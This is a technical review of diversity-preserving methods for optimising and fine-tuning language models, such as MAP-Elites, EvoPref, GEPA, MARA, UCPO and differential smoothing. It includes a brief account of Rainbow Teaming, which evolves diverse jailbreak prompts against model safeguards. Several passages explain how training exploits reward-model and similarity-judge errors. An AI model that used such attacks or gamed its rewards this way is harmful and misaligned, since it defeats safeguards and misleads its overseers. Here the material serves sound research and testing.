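Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley began developing in 2008, selects candidates for how unusual their behaviour is and ignores their performance. The researcher first chooses how to describe behaviour, such as by the place where a simulated robot ends up. A candidate's novelty is the average distance between its behaviour, described this way, and that of its nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. As a behaviour becomes common, its novelty falls, so the search shifts towards less common behaviours.

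Ignoring performance can help when the objective is misleading. In one of Lehman and Stanley's experiments, a robot had to reach the end of a maze in which the direct route led to dead ends. Selection for closeness to the goal solved the maze in three of 40 runs, and novelty search in 39. Under the closeness measure, robots stuck behind a wall near the goal scored higher than robots that had started on the longer correct route. But novelty search can waste time on unusual but useless behaviours, particularly when the space of possible behaviours is large.

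Quality-diversity algorithms look for behaviours that are both different and good. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It divides the possible behaviours into cells and stores the highest-scoring candidate found for each cell. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Choose a stored candidate at random and mutate it.
2. Measure the new candidate's score and its behaviour.
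3. Find the cell that matches the behaviour.
4. Store the new candidate if the cell is empty or its current occupant has a lower score.

For bedtime stories, a developer might define six cells by tone (funny, sad or frightening) and length (short or long). If the best short sad story scores 0.70 and a long funny story scores 0.95, the archive keeps both, because each competes only with stories in its own cell. A new short sad story that scores 0.72 replaces the old one. Separate cells remove the competition between different kinds of story that makes a small lead in reward so damaging under a weak KL penalty.

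The variety that MAP-Elites preserves depends on which features define its cells. If the cells record only tone and length, the archive could contain six stories with the same plot. Adding more features soon becomes impractical, since ten bands on each of six features would make a million cells. When the outputs are text, a program must also classify the tone or topic of each one, and its mistakes put outputs in the wrong cells. An archive can also keep a poor candidate because nothing better has appeared in its cell, so a developer may need to set a minimum score.

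An archive does not correct errors in the score either. If a reward model overrates padding that sounds confident, the highest-scoring response in each cell may be padded in a different style. The archive then contains different ways to exploit the same error.

One use for the whole archive is testing a model's safeguards. Testers benefit from finding many kinds of weakness, since blocking only the most effective attack might leave the others working. *Rainbow Teaming* applies MAP-Elites to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and over 90% of its attacks succeeded, according to Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) in *EvoPref*.

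### A test on language models: EvoPref

Guo and colleagues' own method, EvoPref, applies these ideas to training on preferences. It keeps the parameters of Mistral-7B-Instruct fixed. Each candidate is an adapter, a small set of added parameters that changes the model's behaviour. With the paper's settings, an adapter has about 6.8 million parameters, roughly 0.1% as many as the model.

A population of 32 adapters evolves for 50 generations. In each generation, every adapter answers the same 256 prompts. A reward model scores helpfulness, the safety classifier Llama Guard scores harmlessness, and 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, provide an honesty score. NSGA-II ranks the adapters on the three scores. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks two adapters and takes the one in the better layer, or the less crowded one if they are in the same layer. It then adds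 random noise to the parent's parameters. In 30% of cases, it also mixes in the parameters of an adapter from a separate archive.

The archive is a grid of 1,000 cells, with ten bands for each of the three objective scores. Each cell holds one adapter, which is replaced only if a new adapter dominates it. This resembles MAP-Elites, but the cells are defined only by the objective scores, not by style, topic or method. Two adapters whose scores fall in the same bands therefore compete for one cell, even if they write very different answers.

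Guo and colleagues ran each method 30 times with different random seeds and gave every method the same amount of computation. Their main measure, preference coverage, is the percentage of 50 clusters of test prompts on which accuracy exceeds 60%. They also measured Self-BLEU, which is lower when answers share less wording. The table shows the median results.

| Method | Preference coverage | Self-BLEU |
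|---|---|---|
| ORPO (gradient training on preference pairs) | 70.0% | 0.389 |
| CMA-ES (evolution on a weighted sum) | 72.5% | 0.361 |
| MOEA/D (evolution with 32 sets of weights) | 76.9% | 0.342 |
| SMS-EMOA (evolution selecting by hypervolume) | 78.2% | 0.327 |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 0.297 |
| EvoPref without the archive | 71.2% | 0.343 |
| EvoPref without crowding distance | 70.0% | 0.352 |
| Random search | 68.8% | 0.379 |

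Replacing gradients with evolution accounts for little of the improvement in coverage. CMA-ES, which evolves candidates towards a single weighted score, gained only 2.5 percentage points over ORPO. Using three separate objectives was not enough either, since EvoPref without its archive still used all three but covered slightly less than CMA-ES. Coverage rose well above these levels only in methods that also spread their candidates over different trade-offs. Explicitly preserving diversity therefore probably produced most of the gain. The archive and crowding distance seem to depend on each other, because removing either eliminated nearly all of the advantage over ORPO.

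Quality did not fall as coverage rose. On RewardBench, a test of agreement with preferred answers, EvoPref scored 75.5% and ORPO 75.0%. The EvoPref adapter chosen for safety answered 93.8% of adversarial prompts safely, compared with 89.7% for ORPO, but its RewardBench score was slightly lower, at 74.8%. On 500 real user requests not used in the evolution, coverage was 79.8% for EvoPref and 67.1% for ORPO.

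### How far the EvoPref result goes

Guo and colleagues compare EvoPref's final archives, which contained 187 adapters on average, with ORPO runs that each produced one. They do not explain how they calculate coverage for a whole archive. If a cluster counts as covered when any adapter passes the 60% threshold, a larger collection has an advantage. Ten models that each covered a random 70% of clusters would together cover almost all of them, even without a method for preserving diversity.

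The reported values add to the uncertainty. With 50 clusters, one run's coverage must be a multiple of 2%, so the median of 30 runs must be a whole number of percentage points. Values such as 82.5% and 67.1% therefore require further averaging that the paper does not describe.

The tests that remove components have a related problem. Removing the archive takes away both a source of parents for crossover and the collection that EvoPref returns, so the fall to 71.2% could come from a weaker search or a smaller set of final models. The test without crowding distance is more informative because the archive remains.

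A fairer comparison would use the same computation to train several models by gradient descent with different reward weights, or to make rewarded soups by averaging such models, and then evaluate them as a group. Without it, we can't tell how much of EvoPref's benefit comes from evolution and how much from having many models. The results are also little evidence of what one user would experience with one adapter. Guo and colleagues read 100 sampled answers and found that different members of the archive specialised in concise, cautious or balanced answers, so much of the variety may exist only between adapters.

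The scores used for selection are all proxies, and they overlap with the final tests. Llama Guard scores harmlessness both during the evolution and in the safety evaluation, and the 100 TruthfulQA questions used for selection are among the 817 used for testing. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human evaluation. The evidence comes from one team and almost entirely from one base model, with only preliminary trials at 13 billion parameters.

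Random changes worked surprisingly well. A run creates only about 1,600 new adapters, each with millions of parameters, yet the result slightly outperformed gradient training on quality as well as coverage. Chen, Lin and colleagues' survey gives reasons to expect slow progress under these conditions, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

The paper's theoretical argument does not support its numbers. It gives a lower bound for the share of distinct preference modes that the search should find:

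1 − exp(−μT / (gᵐ × c))

Here μ is the population size (32), T is the number of generations (50), gᵐ is the number of cells (1,000) and c is the average number of cells per mode, which Guo and colleagues put at about 4. The exponent is −1,600/4,000, or −0.4, and the formula gives 0.33. They report a prediction of about 0.80 and describe it as consistent with their observed coverage, but the formula gives 0.80 only if c is about 1.

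The formula also treats a mode that occupies more cells as harder to find. If new adapters landed in cells at random, such a mode would be easier to find, so c would belong in the numerator and the formula would predict over 99%. Support for EvoPref therefore has to come from its experiments.

*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), by the same researchers, describes a related method that evolves the numerical representation of a prompt and leaves the model unchanged. It reports that the method's archives found 34% more edge cases in software testing and produced fine-tuning data that raised accuracy by 8.3%. Variety has measurable value in these uses, but the work does not independently confirm EvoPref.

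### Keeping variety to find one better solution

An archive can also help when the developer wants only one final answer. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) improves the prompts of systems built on language models. It runs a prompt on a few examples, then has a language model read the results and write a revised prompt. If the revision does better on those examples, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool.

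Diversity matters when GEPA chooses which prompt to revise next. GEPA treats each example in the larger set as a separate objective. It finds the highest score any prompt has achieved on each example and considers only prompts that match that score on at least one example. It then removes dominated prompts and chooses among the rest at random, favouring those that are best on more examples.

Suppose one prompt solves 80% of the examples but fails every question involving dates, and another solves 60% but handles dates correctly. A search that always revises the prompt with the highest average score would never build on the second one. GEPA keeps it, so a later revision can build on how it handles dates.

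Agrawal and colleagues tested this choice by comparing GEPA with a version that always revised the prompt with the best average score. Using Qwen3-8B on four tasks, the average score rose from 48.8% before optimisation to 61.3% with GEPA and 54.9% with the alternative. The largest difference was on IFBench, a test of following instructions, where GEPA scored 38.6% and the alternative scored 30.4%, below the original prompt's 36.9%.

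This comparison isolates the effect of selection better than EvoPref's comparison with ORPO does, because both versions end with one prompt. It supports the claim that keeping varied candidates helps a search avoid dead ends. It doesn't show that the final prompt produces more varied answers, and GEPA isn't designed to increase that variety.

GEPA's rule is also stricter than Pareto optimality, since a prompt must have the best score on at least one example. With hundreds of examples as objectives, almost every prompt could be non-dominated, so the stricter rule keeps the pool smaller. But it can discard a good compromise, such as the partial answer in the earlier example of a risky request, which is Pareto-optimal but best on neither goal.

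AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses an archive in a similar way to improve computer programs. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests score the result. A database stores earlier programs and supplies some as examples for the next proposal. The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with island populations, which evolve separately so that one successful program does not immediately replace all the others.

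AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. Its developers, Novikov and colleagues, also tested a version that always started from the original program instead of building on its own discoveries, and it performed worse on the two kinds of problem they tried. But this version removed the whole evolutionary process, so the test does not show how much of AlphaEvolve's success came from keeping a diverse archive rather than from repeatedly improving the best program.

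## Training objectives that reward variety directly

An archive can hold different solutions in separate candidates, but most developers release one model, so any variety must come from that model. When a policy is judged by the average score of its individual outputs, a varied policy cannot score higher than one that always repeats the same top-scoring answer. Several research teams have therefore made an answer's reward depend on how likely a model is to produce it, or on the other answers to the same question.

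### Making every good answer equally likely

Under a KL penalty, answers with equal rewards keep the reference model's proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues cancel this inherited imbalance with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. In each batch, the software picks an anchor z, the good answer with the highest reference probability. Answers below the threshold keep their usual reward, and every good answer y gets

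R(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

When this reward replaces R(y) in the formula for the optimum, π_ref(y) cancels, so every good answer has the same probability in the target.

Suppose the reference model uses a common correct method 99 times as often as a rare one. The ordinary target keeps this 99:1 ratio. MARA adds a bonus of β × log 99, or about 4.6β, to the reward for the rare method, which makes the target ratio 1:1. At β = 0.001 the bonus is only 0.0046, so it may take a long time to overcome the gradient updates, which favour the common method.

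MARA also ignores differences in reward above the threshold. Two essays that score 0.901 and 0.900 become equally likely if both are above it. This removes the effect of noise in the reward model, but also the effect of any real difference in quality. If the range of rewards is unknown, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch, so some answers count as good even when the whole batch is poor.

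MARA is vulnerable to errors in the reward model. An ordinary KL penalty discourages strange text that the reward model scores too highly, because the reference model rarely produces such text. MARA removes this protection for any text that passes the threshold.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, reports that MARA improved diversity and performance in language models and in models that generate molecules. MARA worked with either direction of the KL penalty, whereas both ordinary penalties failed. The language tests included tasks with and without checkable answers.

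Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, pursue the same target without a KL penalty. Their method, UCPO, maximises

log(accuracy) − λ × KL(u ‖ q)

Here q is the model's distribution over correct answers, u is the uniform distribution over those answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The only optimal policy is always correct and gives every correct answer equally often. Lochab and colleagues prove that this policy is also the safest if some correct answers later stop working. For example, with four correct answers, an even spread keeps 75% of its probability on valid answers after any one of them fails, while a policy that gives one answer 91% of the time keeps only 9% if that answer fails.

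UCPO changes how much each sampled answer counts. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and a group contains three copies of the first and one of the second. GRPO gives the first answer three quarters of the positive update. UCPO mixes equal weights with weights inversely proportional to probability, so the first answer's share falls to 62.5% at λ = 0.5 and 50% at λ = 1. The total positive update stays the same. For a simple choice among complete answers, the softmax gradient implies that the gap between the two answers still widens until accuracy passes 1 − λ, and then narrows.

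Lochab and colleagues tested UCPO on five mathematics benchmarks, using three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Average pass@64 was 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO. Average first-attempt accuracy was 2.0 points lower for the smallest model and nearly the same for the other two. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 13.3 points on AIME 2024, which is equivalent to solving four more problems.

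MARA and UCPO don't require a rule for what makes two solutions different, so they treat every distinct text as a separate answer. If one method can be worded in a thousand ways and another in ten, giving every text equal probability gives the first method 99% of the total. A model can also move towards the target by rewording one solution. Length is also a problem, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 1,000-token answer is almost 10²³ times less likely than a 500-token one. Weighting answers by the inverse of their probability would then put almost all the weight on the longest correct answer, unless the software corrects for length.

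### Matching probability to reward

Inverse probability scaling, the remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, works on outcomes instead of texts. An outcome is whatever a program identifies as the result, such as a particular colouring of a graph. The method divides each reward by the probability of its outcome, which cancels the advantage that common outcomes have in the ordinary gradient. With rewards r_i and probabilities p_i, the logits then change at the rate

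dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i × Σ r_k

This is zero when p_i equals r_i divided by the sum of all the rewards, so each outcome's share is proportional to its reward.

The software estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, with 12 reaching outcome A and four reaching outcome B, ordinary GRPO makes no update because the rewards are equal. Inverse scaling divides each reward by the outcome's estimated probability, which gives 1.33 for A and 4 for B. After normalisation, the advantages are −0.58 for A and +1.73 for B, so training moves probability from A to B until they are equally common.

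When rewards differ, sampling outcomes in proportion to their reward lowers the average reward. Two outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5 get probabilities of two thirds and one third, so the average is 0.83, compared with 1.0 for always choosing the better outcome. If one outcome has a reward of 1.0 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the best outcome gets only 9% of the probability. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the target distribution. For example, adding 1.0 to the rewards of 1.0 and 0.5 changes the split to 57% and 43%, whereas it would not change the optimum under a KL penalty.

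The first test used a grid with several equally good corners. In two dimensions, GRPO put most of its probability on one corner, while inverse scaling found all four and reduced the distance from the intended distribution by 89%. In four dimensions, the reduction was only 29%. In the earlier test with 35 paths to one endpoint and seven to another, inverse scaling kept both endpoints about equally common, but the policy still settled on a few paths to each because the method preserves only the differences recorded in the outcome label.

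The clearest results come from HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model proposes explanations that fit some data. Each problem has a known, finite set of valid explanations. The table shows the share of these explanations that appeared in the trained model's samples.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
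| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The 43.9% for causal graphs was the best result from 15 settings, which varied the group size and the limit on how far the scaling could raise a reward. The other results ranged from 17.6% to 42.2% with no steady pattern, so the size of the gain depends heavily on tuning. Even the lowest result was slightly above GRPO's.

In a search for drug-like molecules, inverse scaling also found more distinct molecules above a reward threshold than REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning system. With one reward function and 10,000 evaluations, it found 7,371 molecules above a threshold of 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, and 1,580 above 0.85, compared with 418. With a harder reward function and 5,000 evaluations, REINVENT found one molecule above 0.80 on average, while inverse scaling found 1,478.

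This method requires a reliable outcome label. If the label changes with trivial details, such as variable names in a program, a model can earn a larger reward by varying those details. Open-ended writing has no obvious outcome label.

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) also aim to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns a quantity called flow for each step. The flow into a partly built object must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into a finished object must equal its reward. If the network chooses each step in proportion to its flow, it produces finished objects in proportion to their rewards. An endpoint with 35 paths has no advantage over one with seven, because the flows along all the paths to an endpoint add up to its reward. In a language model, however, each text has only one path, its sequence of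 tokens, so this benefit doesn't extend to different texts that express the same solution. GFlowNets also typically need extra networks or a learned normalising constant.

FlowRL trains language models to match a target distribution proportional to the exponential of the reward. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that FlowRL remains prone to collapse because it minimises a reverse KL divergence, and proposes distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO). DMPO gives each answer in a group a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the answer's reward and α is a temperature. It then adds the squared differences between these shares and the model's own to the GRPO loss.

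The targets differ most in how they treat a mediocre answer. In the table, the reference model gives a common good answer 30% of the time, a rare good one 10% and a mediocre one 60%. Each good answer has a reward of 1.0, and the mediocre one has a reward of 0.5. UCPO counts only the two good answers as correct.

| Target | Common good answer | Rare good answer | Mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|---|
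| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| MARA, β = 0.1 and threshold 0.9 | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.7% |
| UCPO | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Proportional to reward | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Proportional to exp(reward/α), α = 1 | 38% | 38% | 23% |

DMPO does not fully reach the last of these targets. To avoid favouring short answers, it calculates the model's shares from the average log probability per token. A perfect match therefore fixes these averages rather than the probabilities of whole answers. At α = 1, if two 400-token answers differ in reward by 0.1, their probabilities would differ by a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁷, although the paper states that the factor would be e^0.1. The squared difference is also the same in both directions, so the results are weak evidence on whether forward KL is better than reverse KL.

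The tests used models with seven billion parameters and hard optimisation problems such as planning short routes. Solutions were scored mainly on their quality relative to a standard solver's. On problems presented as images, DMPO scored 43.1%, GRPO 38.4% and FlowRL 38.9%. Average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% for DMPO, 42.5% for GRPO and 40.2% for FlowRL. These results measure quality rather than variety, and the researchers report that entropy was lower under DMPO than under GRPO. The poor results for FlowRL, here and on HypoSpace, come from teams proposing competing methods.

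### Scoring a set of answers

A diversity score for a whole group must be converted into a reward for each answer. Giving every answer the group's score would have no effect in GRPO, because subtracting the group's average reward would cancel it. A common solution is leave-one-out credit, which gives each answer the full group's score minus the group's score without that answer.

Pass@k training rewards a set of k answers if at least one is correct. A correct answer adds to the reward only if all the others in the set are wrong. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the software calculates each answer's credit by averaging its contribution over every set of four that includes it. If only one answer is correct, it gets a credit of 1. If two are correct, each gets 0.57, and if five are correct, each gets 0.03. If six are correct, each gets nothing, because every set of four contains at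 least two correct answers.

Training on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, shifts effort from easy problems to hard ones, because pass@k barely rises once the model solves a problem often. This can slow the narrowing by stopping updates on problems the model already solves. But all the correct answers in a group of attempts get the same credit, so the training does not favour a rare solution over a common one, and a model that always gives the same right answer still earns the full reward.

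In Lochab and colleagues' experiments, pass@k training raised pass@64 by an average of 2.0 points compared with GRPO but lowered first-attempt accuracy by 5.6 points. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, also found that one such method slightly raised pass@64 but lowered first-attempt accuracy. Training with it collapsed on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They suggest that withholding reward from correct answers makes the gradient noisier. In the tests of DMPO, two versions of pass@k training found valid solutions at least as often as GRPO did, but their quality scores were 33.3% and 34.8%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO.

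Other methods reward differences between the answers themselves. *SetPO* (2026) measures the semantic similarity of the answers in a group, estimates how crowded the region around each one is, and gives each answer leave-one-out credit for the set's diversity. As a simplified example, suppose a group contains three copies of answer A and one of answer B, and diversity is the share of pairs that differ. The full set scores 3/6. Without B it scores 0, and without one copy of A it scores 2/3, so B's credit is +0.50 and each copy of A gets −0.17. *SetPO* proves that rarer modes bring larger diversity gains under its own measure. It reports higher accuracy than strong baselines on mathematics and combinatorial tasks while maintaining solution diversity, across many model sizes.

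If a developer adds a bonus for variety to the reward, a wrong answer can get the bonus just by being different. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces Darling, a method that instead multiplies an answer's quality by its semantic distinctness, so a wrong answer with a quality of 0 gets no reward. A mediocre answer can still get a higher reward than a better one if it is more distinct. For example, an answer with a quality of 0.6 and a distinctness of 0.8 receives 0.48, while one with a quality of 0.9 and a distinctness of 0.2 receives only 0.18. The paper reports that Darling preserved diversity in several model families and sizes, on tasks with and without checkable answers.

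These rewards, like the GAN discriminators that receive several samples at once, can detect repetition that a score for one output misses. But they depend on a similarity judge, and training will exploit its errors. If the judge relies on embeddings, a model may be rewarded for changing the vocabulary or adding an irrelevant example while repeating the same idea.

### Entropy and wrong answers

An entropy bonus is computed from the model's own probabilities, without a judge, outcome label or threshold. Its weakness is that a model can earn the whole bonus by varying its wording, without producing different solutions. Suppose a model always writes the same proof but chooses evenly between two synonyms at 50 places. Its outputs have 50 bits of entropy, while those of a model that chooses evenly among four different proofs, each with fixed wording, have only 2 bits.

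The bonus also rewards variety among wrong answers, which is of no use to the user. Because wrong answers usually far outnumber right ones, this can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose a question has ten correct texts, each with a reward of 1, and a million wrong ones, each with a reward of 0. At an entropy weight of 0.1, each correct text is about 22,000 times as likely as each wrong one in the target distribution, but total accuracy is only 18%. At a weight of 0.05, it is 99.98%. This is consistent with Lochab and colleagues' finding that the entropy bonus was sensitive to its weight. But it contradicts their theorem that the uniform policy over correct answers is the exact optimum for any sufficiently small entropy weight. Wrong answers keep some probability at every positive weight, so the optimum only approaches that policy.

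Lochab and colleagues compared several methods using the same training data. The first two columns of results are averages over their three models and five benchmarks. The last column is the average share of mathematical expressions in a correct answer that do not appear in the other correct answers to the same problem.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Distinct expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.1% | 74.3% | 0.182 |
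| Entropy bonus in the objective | 40.3% | 75.2% | 0.154 |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 39.5% | 77.0% | 0.181 |
| Pass@k training | 35.5% | 76.3% | 0.187 |
| UCPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 0.215 |

The entropy bonus slightly increased coverage but made correct answers more alike, perhaps because much of the added randomness went into wording or mistakes. UCPO had the best results for both coverage and variety, though Lochab and colleagues designed it and ran all the comparisons themselves.

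Whether an entropy bonus helps may depend on how many correct solutions a task has. Gai and colleagues measured how adding one affected pass@8 on four tasks.

| Task | Average number of correct solutions found | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

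The trend fits the explanation that extra variety helps only where there are more right answers to find, though four tasks that also differ in other ways are limited evidence. An entropy penalty had the opposite effect, improving results on mathematics and worsening them on Countdown.

Gai and colleagues' method, differential smoothing, subtracts γ₊ log π(y) from the advantage when an answer y is correct and adds γ₋ log π(y) when it is wrong. Because log π(y) is negative, unlikely correct answers get the largest bonus and unlikely wrong answers the largest penalty, so the method encourages variety only among correct answers, where it is useful.

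The theoretical version uses the base model's probabilities and a KL penalty, so it is easy to compare with MARA. If the base model is 99 times as likely to use one correct method as another, the ratio in the target distribution is 99^(1 − γ₊/β). This is about 10:1 when γ₊ is half of β, and 1:1 when they are equal, as under MARA. If γ₊ exceeds β, the originally rarer method becomes the more common one. In practice, Gai and colleagues use the current model's probabilities because this makes training more stable.

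On models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, differential smoothing raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points over GRPO on mathematics benchmarks. It also did better than versions that changed the advantages of only the correct answers or only the wrong ones. In another test, the GRPO model scored 9.5 points higher than the base model on pass@1 but 3.8 points lower on pass@8,192. The model trained with differential smoothing scored 12.7 points higher than the base model on pass@1 and 1.6 points higher on pass@8,192, which shows that training can improve first answers without reducing coverage.

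The paper also claims to prove that the method beats a general entropy bonus on both correctness and diversity. But the inequality for diversity is reversed as printed, because the paper defines its measure so that a lower value means more variety.

Differential smoothing needs only a correctness check, but it shares UCPO's problem with rewording and length. With the γ₊ of 0.03 used on Countdown, a correct answer with a log probability of −50 gets a bonus of 1.5 and one at −80 gets 2.4, even if the second is the same solution in more words.

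### A correction or a second objective

The rewards determine whether variety competes with the original goal. If all correct answers earn 1 and all wrong ones earn 0, the objective is incomplete because it does not specify how a model should divide its probability among the correct answers. UCPO completes it by favouring variety among them. Its optimum is fully accurate, so variety does not reduce accuracy in principle, and any loss of accuracy in an experiment comes from training or from the limits of the model. Differential smoothing and MARA have the same purpose when rewards are binary.

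When rewards are graded, a method that increases variety by making a worse answer more common sacrifices some quality. Inverse probability scaling does this when it gives a third of the probability to an outcome with half the reward of another. Darling does it when it rewards a distinct but weaker answer more than an excellent common one, and a general entropy bonus does it even with binary rewards. Even when quality and variety are combined in one number, the developer still has to decide how much quality to give up. In MARA, the threshold determines this amount, because all answers above it are treated as equally good.

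Pass@k training replaces the original objective with the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits a programmer who can test all k answers, but a user who sees only one is less likely to get a correct answer and doesn't benefit from the extra coverage.

### Solutions that training no longer samples

Most of these methods can reward a rare answer only when it appears in a sample, so even a large bonus does little for a solution that the model has almost stopped producing. d'Aliberti and colleagues address this with replay, storing the first correct example of every distinct solution the model finds for each training question. Training then combines the usual reinforcement learning update with supervised learning on the stored examples, giving each solution equal weight. The method resembles an archive, except that a single model has to learn all the stored solutions.

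An experiment on ModeBench compared replay with UCPO, SetPO and other methods, using a half-billion-parameter model and five random seeds. The other methods brought large gains on some of the five kinds of task, but not consistently on all of them. Replay combined with MaxRL, another reinforcement learning method, raised pass@8 by 90% relative to a GRPO variant and nearly doubled the effective number of distinct solutions. Replay also improved accuracy and diversity in models with one and three billion parameters. The comparison favours replay in one respect, because replay uses the program's solution labels, which UCPO does not need.

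Equal weighting accounts for part of the benefit. Replaying solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, instead of equally, led to about 0.6 fewer distinct solutions per graph-colouring problem and lowered pass@8 by 6.6 points. A KL penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity generally lowered accuracy, except on the Python and meal-planning tasks, where the reference model was already varied enough for the penalty to do better.

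d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested whether the extra solutions were useful. They took eight answers from a model, removed one option from the task, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked the answers again. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left. Replay cannot preserve a solution that the model has never found, however, and it needs a program that can tell one solution from another.
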